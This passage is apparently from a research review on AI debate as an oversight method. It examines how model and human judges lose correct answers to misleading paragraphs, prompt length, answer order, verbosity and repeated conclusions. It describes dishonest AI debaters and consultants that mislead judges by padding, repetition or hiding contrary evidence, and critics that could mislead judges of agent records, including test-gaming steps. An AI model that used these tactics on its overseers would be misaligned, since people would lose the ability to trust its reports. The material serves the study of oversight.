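| New misleading paragraph every round | 64.4% | 56.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

One neutral paragraph lowered the models' accuracy by 2.2 and 0.8 points, while a misleading paragraph of the same length lowered it by 36 and 30. Even the small drops may not be due to length, since chance errors on a second attempt would also lower accuracy a little.

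In the main experiment, a question that a model got wrong counted as wrong in all later rounds, and the neutral condition probably used the same rule. If so, the loss per round did not grow as the conversation got longer. Qwen lost 2.2% of its correct answers in the first round and between 0.8% and 1.0% of the remaining ones in each later round. GPT-4o lost between 0.5% and 1.0% in every round.

In the same table, Qwen had lost 4.9 points more after four rounds of repeated misleading paragraphs than after one misleading paragraph followed by neutral text, and GPT-4o had lost 2.2 points more. Repeating a bare insistence on the wrong answer also had little further effect. Across all eleven models, average accuracy was 50.9% after the first round of insistence and 41.7% after the fourth. If each round had overturned as large a share of the remaining correct answers as the first, accuracy would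 have fallen to about 7%. The repeated claim evidently didn't work as new evidence each time, although the answers that survived the first round were presumably also the hardest to overturn.

The experiment can't show whether a misleading paragraph has less effect as neutral text accumulates after it. If an answer that flips is counted as wrong in every later round, the model gets no credit for changing it back. The added text was also short, at one paragraph per round, so these results cover conversations of perhaps a thousand words.

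### Longer prompts that lowered accuracy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one behind the image questions, found a much larger effect of length in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They were studying whether language models can write useful instructions for themselves from past attempts. Their models solved problems rather than judging arguments, but one part of the work isolates the effect of prompt length.

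Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, attempted competition mathematics problems with or without worked examples before them. The examples were successful solutions to other problems, either chosen at random or retrieved for their resemblance to the target problem. The retrieved examples came from harder problems and were much longer.

| Examples before the problem | Average prompt tokens | Right | Gave an example's answer | Wrong in another way |
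|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | question only | 87.5% | – | 12.5% |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% | 9.2% |

Going from one retrieved example to three lowered the model's accuracy by 42 points. Most of the drop came from responses that answered one of the examples instead of the problem at the end. Excluding those responses, accuracy was 87.5% with no examples, 80% with one (a 3,807-token prompt) and 74% with three (11,112 tokens). This comparison is rough because the problems the model did attempt may have differed in difficulty.

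The large drop is therefore more consistent with distance and competition between questions than with a general loss of ability. The effect also depends on the model. With three random examples, Ministral lost 19 points, Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 and Gemma 4 E4B gained 10. Much of Gemma's gain probably came from better answer formatting. Without examples, it often failed to put its final answer in the required box, but its accuracy was above 90% when measured with a grader that could find the answer anyway.

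Longer examples might have been worse examples, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a second test. They paired each of 318 problems with a paraphrase that had the same underlying solution. Placing the paraphrase before its problem as an example raised accuracy well above that of both the plain prompt and a prompt with unrelated examples. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating the paraphrase or adding unrelated examples. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below its level with no examples. It declined even when they only repeated the paraphrase, so they conclude that length alone is enough to cause the decline.

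That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers seem to have dropped any paraphrase with the same final answer as the original, so each repetition would have shown the model a very similar question with a different answer. Copying that answer is an error, and the model was already prone to copying. Repeating one worked example many times therefore tests repeated exposure as much as token count. A cleaner test of length would pad the prompt with text that contains no question or answer, like the neutral paragraphs in the image experiment.

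Hong, Troynikov and Huber reported in 2025 that models do worse as their input grows, which they called "context rot". Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite this as consistent with their own result. They also mention earlier work in which a few worked examples helped but many did harm.

### Debates with more arguments to keep track of

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell how the arguments in a debate relate to each other. Unlike the image questions and the mathematics problems, this task involves following an exchange. The debates came from three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 entries in Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) each read the arguments as a numbered list and ranked them by strength.

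The correct ranking came from a formula that scores each argument by its place in the debate. Every argument starts at 0.5, an attack lowers its score, and support raises it. In the planet example, "Mercury orbits in 88 days" drops to 0.25 when someone objects that 88 days is the length of its year, not its day. If someone attacks that objection, the objection drops to 0.25 and the first argument recovers to 0.375. The score does not depend on whether a claim is true, so a model can rank arguments badly by this standard and still reach the right verdict.

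The researchers measured agreement with the formula by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column shows results for prompts with three worked examples and instructions to reason step by step.

| Debate | Arguments | Plain instructions | Examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
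| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Debatepedia, average | 13 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models do better on shorter debates. The last column supports this, but with plain instructions the models did no better on the short Debatepedia debates than on the longest act of the play. Only three debates were long or came from the play, so differences in subject matter could account for much of the pattern. The prompts with worked examples contained the most text and gave the best results, another case where useful text helped.

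The models also had trouble identifying which arguments attacked or supported which others. Given one worked example, they scored 0.71 out of 1 on recovering these links in the shortest act and between 0.51 and 0.56 in the two longer ones. A judge that loses track of which objection answers which claim may still accept an argument that has been refuted, an error that does not occur in a one-round debate.

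Sanayei and colleagues also split the Debatepedia arguments into four groups by length and by place in the debate. Each group has only about 60 arguments, so small differences mean little.

| Correlation with the formula | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By length, shortest to longest: plain instructions | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| By length: examples and reasoning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
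| By place, earliest to latest: plain instructions | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| By place: examples and reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

With plain instructions, the models were best at ranking the shortest arguments. With examples and reasoning, the length of an argument no longer mattered, but its position still did, and the models had the most trouble with the earliest arguments. This may be because the score of an early argument depends on later replies and on the replies to those, so the model has to connect passages that are far apart.

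The order of the arguments affects performance even when the length stays the same. When the researchers shuffled the arguments for Llama 3 70B, keeping only related arguments in a logical sequence, its best correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.38 to 0.33 on the play. The model had relied partly on the natural flow of the conversation, which a transcript loses when two debaters write at the same time or jump between points.

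### Token count, task and model strength

The harmless additions were mostly short. A 900-word debate has about 1,200 tokens, and the shortest mathematics prompt with examples had three times as many. But token count can't be the whole explanation, because judges gained from reading articles of about 5,000 tokens, while Ministral lost 19 points when its prompt reached 3,859 tokens.

The content of the text seems to matter more than its length. An article about the question helps the judge answer it, but worked examples contain other questions and answers, and a model can mistake one of those questions for its own. A debate transcript has only one official question, which removes the most obvious source of this mistake. A debater can still cause it by arguing about a similar question, such as how long Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. The two inattentive verdicts in Kenton and colleagues' debates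 look like examples of this, as do the verdicts on ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour. Because the confusion favours one side in these cases, the errors will look like the result of persuasion.

The answer format also matters. A solver writes its answer freely and can give any number it has seen, including the answer to another problem, but a judge has to pick one of the two options in the prompt.

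Stronger models appear to cope better with long text, though no experiment varied both text length and model strength in a judge with prior knowledge. In the argument rankings, Llama 3.1 405B did best, while Llama 3 8B struggled with the longer debates and often broke the required format. The judges whose verdicts barely changed between a short and a full debate were also the strong ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. But training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee robustness. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, did worse on the Debatepedia rankings than all four general-purpose models, partly because it kept breaking the output format.

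Length therefore does little to explain why a capable judge reading a few hundred words per side gets known questions wrong. In the control, neutral text lowered accuracy by a couple of points or less, while persuasive text caused losses many times larger. This argument is weaker for a small judge, and weaker still when the transcript includes other questions or long quotations from elsewhere.

### From 900 words to agent records

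Most experiments on assisted judges have used short texts: 80 to 100 words in JUPE, at most 600 in the debates run by Carro and colleagues, and at most 900 in those run by Kenton and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts are probably longer because they also contain a whole programming problem or puzzle and a proposed solution, but each still concerns one answer to one task.

Overseers will also need to judge the records of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by running commands and acting on the results. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, Zhang, Xu and colleagues let the record grow to 200,000 characters. That is roughly 50,000 tokens, about 40 times the longest debate in Kenton and colleagues' study. We can't tell from results at 1,200 tokens how accurate a judge would be at that length.

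An agent record also has more of the features that caused errors in the mathematics prompts. It contains instructions, intermediate goals and partial answers, which a judge might confuse with the question it has to decide. Much of the rest is routine output irrelevant to the verdict. The decisive evidence may be a single line, or a conflict between two lines thousands of tokens apart, such as an early file edit and a later report that omits it.

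Elasky and colleagues plan to test debates over the records of coding agents. They hope a critic can direct the judge to the steps worth checking, such as an undocumented edit or a test-gaming attempt that looks harmless on its own, so that the judge can check a short passage instead of 50,000 tokens. The judge would then depend on the critic to choose the right steps, and a critic could mislead it without writing anything false by pointing to a real but irrelevant step.

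## Answer order and argument length as biases

Unlike distraction, position bias and verbosity bias make a judge get a known question wrong only when they favour the wrong side. A judge that favours whatever it reads first may reject a right answer that comes second, but the same bias protects a right answer that comes first. A judge that favours the longer argument is at risk only when the wrong side writes more.

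### What a lean towards the first answer costs

Suppose that, after weighing a debate, a judge has log-odds of 2 in favour of Jupiter, which is a probability of 88.1%, and that coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. When Jupiter comes first, its log-odds rise to 3 and the judge picks it 95.3% of the time. When Mercury comes first, Jupiter's log-odds fall to 1 and the judge picks Jupiter 73.1% of the time. An experimenter who puts Jupiter first half of the time will measure an average of 84.2%.

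Balancing the order keeps the bias from favouring either answer overall, but the judge still loses 3.9 points on average. The judge was already close to certain, so the favourable order could add only 7.2 points, while the unfavourable order took away 15.

This calculation assumes that the judge's answers vary from run to run in line with its probabilities. A judge that always picks its more likely answer will choose Jupiter in both orders, because the bias of 1 is smaller than Jupiter's lead of 2. The bias makes such a judge answer wrongly only when it exceeds the lead, and then the judge is wrong every time Mercury comes first.

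| Log-odds gained by coming first | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average | Average if the judge always picks the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 50% |

The same bias raises the accuracy of a judge that leans towards the wrong answer. With log-odds of −2 for the right answer, a judge would pick it 11.9% of the time without the bias and 15.8% with it. Position bias in a balanced experiment therefore pulls accuracy towards 50%, as distraction does. Experimenters can tell the two apart by reporting accuracy separately for each answer order. In the first example, accuracy differs by 22 points between the orders, whereas irrelevant text would lower it about equally in both.

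### Showing the judge both orders

Kenton and colleagues measured position bias by averaging the position of the answer the judge chose, counting the first as 1 and the second as 2. The right answer was equally likely to be in either place, so an unbiased judge would average 1.5. Judges often departed from that average, and by more in debate than in the other protocols. When the researchers ran every question in both orders instead of one random order, the variance of the results fell, but mean accuracy and the average position did not change significantly. They conclude that randomizing the order is enough.

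That is right for measuring average accuracy. But the comparison can't show that position bias is harmless, because the judge has the same bias whether it sees one random order or both opposite orders. The example judge scores 84.2% either way. Measuring how much the bias lowers accuracy would require comparing the judge with an unbiased version of itself.

The larger order bias in debate could make a judge lose known answers even if neither debater persuaded it of anything. If coming first added 0.5 to an answer's log-odds in direct answering and 1 in debate, the example judge would average 87.1% alone and 84.2% after a debate whose arguments cancelled out, a drop of 2.9 points. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the debater who argued for the first option also always came first in the transcript, so the judge could have been favouring the first option, the first speaker or both.

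Khan and colleagues, who found strong biases in their model judges, had the judge read each debate twice, the second time with the debaters swapped. The text stays the same, so any change of verdict comes from the order or from chance. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order, which changes the arguments too. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan's group used only one order, they always put the correct answer first, so a judge's bias toward either position directly affected its measured accuracy. The example judge would score 95.3% in that design and 84.2% after swapping, an 11-point difference that comes entirely from the design. Swapping was therefore a necessary correction for Khan and colleagues, but it made little difference to the results of Kenton and colleagues, who had already randomized the order.

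Asking in both orders can do more than correct the average if the experimenter combines the two results. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, 3 and 1, gives 2 again and removes the bias. If only the verdicts are available, the experimenter can check whether they agree. The example judge picks Jupiter both times in 69.6% of cases, picks Mercury both times in 1.3%, and gives different answers in 29.1%. When the two verdicts agree, they are right 98% of the time. Settling disagreements with a coin flip brings accuracy back to 84.2%, so the gain comes from treating a disagreement as a sign that the question needs another look. Asking twice doubles the amount of judging.

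### The first speaker and the last word

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's final argument, but the first speaker can't answer the second's. A judge that favours the second speaker may therefore be responding sensibly to an unrebutted argument. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage but not position bias, because the judge still reads one argument before the other. Gemma-3-4B's fall in accuracy, for instance, came mostly from simultaneous debates that put the true side second.

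Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns for that 2026 study because the second speaker had an advantage in their earlier experiment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran sequential debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in six pairings, with 290 debates per pairing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

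These questions have no right answers, so the result concerns who wins, not how accurate the judge is. The way the debaters got their sides could instead explain the result. The opening debater chose its position after reading a description of the judge's personality, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own views. It often switched to the position that such a judge would like. The real judge was instead told to be objective. The second speaker therefore often got the position that the models had originally preferred, and the judge may well have preferred it too.

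Reversing who opened did not fix this, because the new opener also chose its side after reading the description. On average, the judge also picked the same side of a dilemma in 86% of its sequential verdicts, which suggests that the side mattered more than who defended it. The last word may still be an advantage, but this experiment can't show how large it is. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, going second made no significant difference to accuracy.

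A recent experiment with human judges found an advantage for the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, taking turns over six speeches. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, the average was 52%, hardly better than guessing. Debate can help people more on other material. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human accuracy on contested claims rose from 63% to 70%.

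The detective experiment had only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The truthful debater spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The 22-point gap therefore compares different stories, and the culprit may have been easier to spot in one pair. But the first speaker won most of the verdicts in both pairs, 63% when it was truthful and 59% when it was not. If the order had no effect, the suspect accused first must have happened to look guiltier in both pairs, which is quite possible with four stories but less likely than in one pair alone.

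Even if the effect is real, it is mostly a problem for unsure judges. A 61% win rate when the judge has no other reason to choose corresponds to a bias of about 0.45 in log-odds. In a balanced experiment, this bias would lower the accuracy of a judge with log-odds of 2 for the right answer by less than one percentage point. These participants had not read the stories and knew nothing about the crimes, so the bias could not have made them get a known question wrong.

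Speaking first also helped in *When Order Matters* (2026), which studied groups of three models that discuss a question in turn and then decide by majority vote. A strong model had 21 points more influence on the group's answer when it spoke before two weak ones than when it spoke after them, and accuracy was 68.8% when it spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The later speakers also voted, and they could adopt the first model's answer before defending one of their own. Debaters in a two-sided debate can't do that because each must defend an assigned answer, so the result is weak evidence about how order affects a separate judge.

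### Position bias in newer model judges

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade a text by choosing a score from a list, and found that some consistently favour the first score on the list and others the last. A few random reorderings of the list were enough to reduce the resulting error for most models, but agreement with human graders improved mainly for those with a strong bias.

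The size of the bias varies just as much. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the verdicts that changed with the order.

| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | Chose the second both times | Chose the first both times | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | −2.35 |

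A negative estimate means the judge prefers the answer in second place. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini and much more biased, so one can't assume that newer models are less biased. If the estimates are log-odds like those in the worked example, a judge that would be 88.1% sure of the right answer without bias would average only 70% across both orders with a bias of 2.35 toward the second place. If it always picked the answer it considered more likely, it would be wrong whenever the right answer came first.

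That probably overstates the danger for known questions. Two competent summaries can be almost equally good, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which position bias was strongest when the candidates were close in quality. This fits the worked example, since a bias that would decide a close call may not change the verdict when the judge strongly favours one answer. A judge that knows Jupiter's day lasts ten hours starts out strongly favouring the right answer. The arguments can weaken that preference, though, so a persuasive case for Mercury and an unfavourable order may together overturn an answer that neither would have overturned alone.

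### Longer messages and padded ones

An experimenter can cancel position bias by swapping the sides, but not verbosity bias, because the same argument is longer in both orders. Suppose the longer argument gains 1 in log-odds from its length. If the two sides are equally likely to write more, the judge with a lead of 2 for the right answer is again right 84.2% of the time on average. If the debater with the wrong answer always writes more, as a debater trained to win can learn to do, the judge is right only 73.1% of the time in either order.

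Length is also hard to separate from quality. A judge that keeps choosing the longer argument may be biased toward length, or the longer arguments may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a statistical correction can't distinguish these explanations using only the verdicts, and that its result will depend on what its designer assumed about the bias. Position is the exception, because an experimenter can show the judge the same pair of texts in both orders. To isolate length, the experimenter has to make the same argument longer without improving it.

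In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that tried to change each other's answers. In the part that used MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they kept only questions the listening model had answered correctly, and the persuading model argued for a wrong option. They first varied the maximum message length. Longer messages persuaded the listening model more often, especially on these factual questions, but not every increase in length helped, and the gains shrank or reversed when messages became very long. This test alone doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content, since a model with more room can also give more reasons.

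Zhao and colleagues then compared different kinds of added text. The persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers sent the argument alone, with that thinking, or with something else in its place. The replacements included padding, random tokens and a repeated conclusion, all as long as the original thinking.

| Text added to the argument | Share of listeners that adopted the persuader's answer |
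|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

The persuader's real thinking added 19.5 points and meaningless padding added 16, so most of the gain didn't depend on the text's content. But adding another model's thinking made the argument less persuasive than adding nothing, probably because some of that thinking contradicted the argument or even supported the right answer.

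This seems to conflict with the image experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in which neutral paragraphs lowered the models' scores by only a point or two. But those paragraphs replaced the misleading argument, whereas the padding here was added to one. Together, the results suggest that extra text does little by itself but strengthens the argument it accompanies. Distraction can't explain that, since it shouldn't favour a side. The two studies also used different models, and several in Zhao and colleagues' study were small, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

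Repeating the conclusion worked best, possibly because the listener attends far more to the conclusion than to the reasons. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, each conclusion token received an average of 0.63% of the attention, and each explanation token 0.03%. When Zhao and colleagues masked the words stating the conclusion, a model that had been persuaded no longer was. They concede that attention doesn't prove what caused an answer, and that masking the conclusion may also hide which option the argument supports.

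Models that reasoned at length before replying were harder to persuade. On the factual questions, turning on this reasoning in the listener lowered the persuaders' success by 3.4 points when the message contained only the argument, and by 10.4 points when the message was longer because it also included the persuader's thinking.

All the success rates on factual questions also include some position bias, because the right answer was always option A and the persuader's answer was always option D. A model that tends to choose the last option would look easier to persuade than it is. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, the ranking of the models stayed the same but the rates changed.

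For human judges, the evidence on length is weaker. In one version of Liu and colleagues' detective debates, one side wrote more than the other, and 11.1 points more verdicts went to that side. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the effect is not significant. The longer side was given an additional reason for its accusation, which could have swayed even judges unaffected by length. The researchers also kept only debates in which the change had moved at least one of six model judges towards the longer side and none away from it, which made an effect more likely to appear.

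### What a word limit can fix

Both of the main debate studies from 2024 limited debaters to 150 words per turn, partly to reduce verbosity bias. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per turn, so the judge read at most 900 words in either protocol. In a consultancy, all of those words argue for one answer, compared with at most 450 in a debate. Verbosity bias could therefore explain some of a consultant's greater power to mislead, although the missing opponent is a more obvious cause.

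A word limit caps the difference in length between two debaters' arguments but doesn't make them equally long. If Jupiter's advocate needs 40 words to say that the planet rotates in ten hours, and Mercury's advocate uses all 150 allowed, the judge still reads almost four times as much text for the wrong answer. Requiring both sides to write the same number of words would close that gap, but the honest debater would then have to pad the argument.

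Neither rule prevents a debater from repeating its conclusion, the most effective addition in Zhao and colleagues' test. In 150 words, a debater can state its answer five times and leave out most of the reasoning. A word limit also puts a right answer at a disadvantage when it takes longer to explain than a wrong one. This matters little for a question about the length of Jupiter's day but a good deal for a mathematical proof.

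Having no length limit can be much worse once debaters train against a judge, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues showed with their unrestricted critic. But that critic could use the extra room for more objections as well as padding, so its success doesn't show how much length alone contributed.

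## Why people acting as judges lose correct answers

A word limit helps people more than it helps language models, because people may stop reading once they feel they have read enough. People also tire over a long session, form an opinion of whoever is advising them, and may want their existing beliefs to turn out right. They remember their first answer, so an experimenter can't easily repeat a question to measure how often the answer changes by chance. The best evidence on lost answers therefore comes from experiments in which each person answered once before reading the arguments and once after.

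### Answers lost and recovered by people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They first answered and rated their confidence. They then went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources, and answered again.

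Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with people, using their statements about science and technology. Each participant judged only one session, so nobody got tired or learned from earlier sessions.

| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| COVID-19, mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
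| COVID-19, sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.35% | 20.65% |

Mainstream judges recovered almost exactly the same share of answers under debate and consultancy, and so did the judges of science and technology. Debate did better because people lost fewer correct answers. Mainstream judges lost 36% of the answers they had got right when working with a consultant, compared with 13% in a debate.

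Sceptical judges recovered slightly fewer answers with debate than with consultancy, but they also lost somewhat fewer, and debate's overall advantage of 4.7 points was not significant (p = 0.2). The 896 COVID-19 sessions came from only 68 people, so each group's figures depend on the habits of 34 individuals.

### When the consultant opposes a right answer

Mainstream judges lost so many correct answers in consultancy because the consultant sometimes argued against their view. The COVID-19 results separate these sessions from those in which the consultant happened to agree with the judge.

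| Judge's first answer and consultant's side | Sessions | Changed: all | Changed: mainstream | Changed: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the consultant agreed | 135 | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Right, and the consultant opposed it | 140 | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Wrong, and the consultant agreed | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Wrong, and the consultant opposed it | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |

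The first row is a rough control. These judges were right and heard a consultant argue for their own answer, yet one in ten switched to the wrong one. No argument for the wrong answer can have persuaded them, but they may have been unsure already, or have distrusted a consultant whose case seemed weak. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, half of the judges switched, so about 40 percentage points of that loss are due to the opposing case. This estimate may be slightly too high, because hearing their answer confirmed probably kept some judges in the first row from switching by chance.

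These judges showed little of the stubbornness that people usually worry about, which would have protected their right answers as well as their wrong ones. They changed their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant opposed them, though the researchers write that disagreement often triggered resistance. Judges gave way more often when the consultant argued for the right answer (75%) than for a wrong one (51%).

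Sceptical judges held on to right answers better than mainstream judges did when a consultant argued against those answers. They were also more likely to drop a wrong answer that the consultant had supported (13 of 47 sessions, compared with 4 of 43). This could be because sceptics give a consultant's advice less weight, whether the consultant agrees or disagrees with them. But a statistical model of the judges' final accuracy showed no reliable difference between the two groups in consultancy (p = 0.11), so this explanation remains a guess.

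People can give up a correct answer when it seems to conflict with a belief they want to keep. One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Someone who strongly believes in masks could accept this at first, then reject it if a consultant presents it as an attack on masks in general. The experiment by Carro and colleagues weakly suggests this effect. Consultants talked people with a false belief about the general topic out of seven of 12 correct answers to the specific question, and people with a true belief out of 11 of 29. These numbers are too small to settle the matter.

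Confident judges lost fewer correct answers in consultancy, but confidence made no clear difference in debate. Among COVID-19 judges, consultancy overturned 26.7% of right answers when judges rated their confidence at 70% or more, and 40.7% when they rated it below 40%. The corresponding figures for debate were 13.1% and 11.8%. The log-odds account predicts a stronger relation. The weak relation suggests that many judges who said they were sure had little basis for their confidence, and their ratings above 80% after the sessions were indeed too high.

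### How many of the lost answers people knew

Most of these judges knew little about the questions. Carro and colleagues wanted to study judges without expertise, so they chose topics that few lay people would know, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Before reading anything, the people in their debate group were right 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some had false beliefs about the topic, and hardly any can have known the answer.

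The losses under consultancy look much like guessing. People lost 18 of their 41 right answers (44%) and corrected 16 of their 39 wrong ones (41%), while tossing a coin both times would change half of each. But people who remember their first answer usually repeat it, so the consultants probably caused many of these changes, pushing people towards the right answer about as often as away from it.

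People in the debate group don't seem to have been guessing, since they lost only four of 38 right answers and corrected 19 of 54 wrong ones. They evidently found something in the two cases that helped them identify the better one. It is less certain how much debate improved their accuracy, because they started ten points below the consultancy group, perhaps partly by bad luck. After reading, the debate group was nine points ahead, but groups of 92 and 80 people could easily differ by that much by chance.

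Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others, so their results help check the first group's low loss rate. One lost seven of 66 right answers, about the same rate as the first group. The other lost 14 of 53, or 26%. People reading the same kind of debate can therefore lose about a tenth or a quarter of their right answers, depending on who takes part.

Judges were right about 63% of the time at first on the COVID-19 claims. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 26 in 100 and guessed another 37 correctly. The mainstream judges lost 23 answers in 100 to consultancy, so nearly all of those could have been lucky guesses. The losses still matter, but this means neither experiment shows how often a consultant makes people give up something they know. Measuring that would require repeating the experiment on questions that people reliably get right.

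### What went wrong in the mistaken verdicts

Two research groups read the transcripts of wrong verdicts and recorded why each judge had gone wrong. Both used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes in 953 human verdicts on arguments by language models. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, mostly studied human advisers, many from a university debating team. Their judges were right 84% of the time in human debates and 74% of the time in human consultancies.

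The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that received each label from the researchers. A verdict could have several labels. A dash means the researchers did not use the label for that protocol or study.

| Cause | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge failed to draw out key evidence | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Judge was inattentive | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
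| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – | – | – |
| False intuition misled the judge | 3% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | – | – | 8% | 25% |
| Judge chose the wrong answer by accident | 3% | 4% | – | – |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |

Inattention contributed to a much larger share of the wrong verdicts in debates than in consultancies, largely because debates produced fewer mistakes of other kinds. Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table shows that inattention contributed to about 2.4 wrong verdicts per 100 consultancies and 3.0 per 100 debates. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues gives 5.2 and 6.1. People miss a clear argument about equally often in both protocols, so a second speaker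 does little to prevent it.

Accidents, in which the judge's written explanation favoured one answer but the judge selected the other, are rarer, at roughly one verdict in 200. Unlike the failure to draw out hidden evidence, accidents and inattention could just as easily cause errors on questions the judge knows. Together they probably cause a few errors per 100 sessions, however good the arguments are.

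In the most common failure in consultancy, a dishonest consultant quoted the parts of the story that seemed to support its answer and left out those that refuted it, and the judge's questions didn't bring them out. If no contrary evidence appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. This failure has no close equivalent on known questions, because the judge already knows the contrary evidence. For example, a judge who knows that Jupiter rotates in ten hours doesn't need a consultant arguing for Mercury to admit it.

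These labels are hindsight judgements by researchers who knew the right answer. Michael and colleagues also had only about 25 wrong verdicts in each human protocol, so the 38% for inattention is about nine debates.

### Judging the adviser as well as the argument

People judge the adviser as well as the argument, which can help or hurt them. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges did much better when the human consultant was honest. The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

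GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023, so a judge who caught it in a lie could infer that it was arguing for the wrong answer. An honest consultant gave no comparable sign that it was right, so judges always had some doubt. They had good reason to be suspicious, because they knew the consultant was as likely to be wrong as right. A newer model that argues fluently for either side would remove the clue that helped judges spot wrong answers.

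In ordinary use, the adviser is usually right, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper on human oversight of AI, by telling evaluators that a model was correct most of the time but not always. The oversight methods they tried had no overall advantage. In one experiment, though, people who saw arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. In another experiment, people who searched the internet before deciding became more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

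Searching makes people more confident in wrong answers if they look mainly for evidence that the model is right. In the planet example, someone checking a model's claim about Mercury might search for "Mercury 88 days" and find many pages that confirm the claim but don't answer the original question. This form of confirmation bias doesn't require attachment to a belief, since the person just starts from the model's answer and looks for support.

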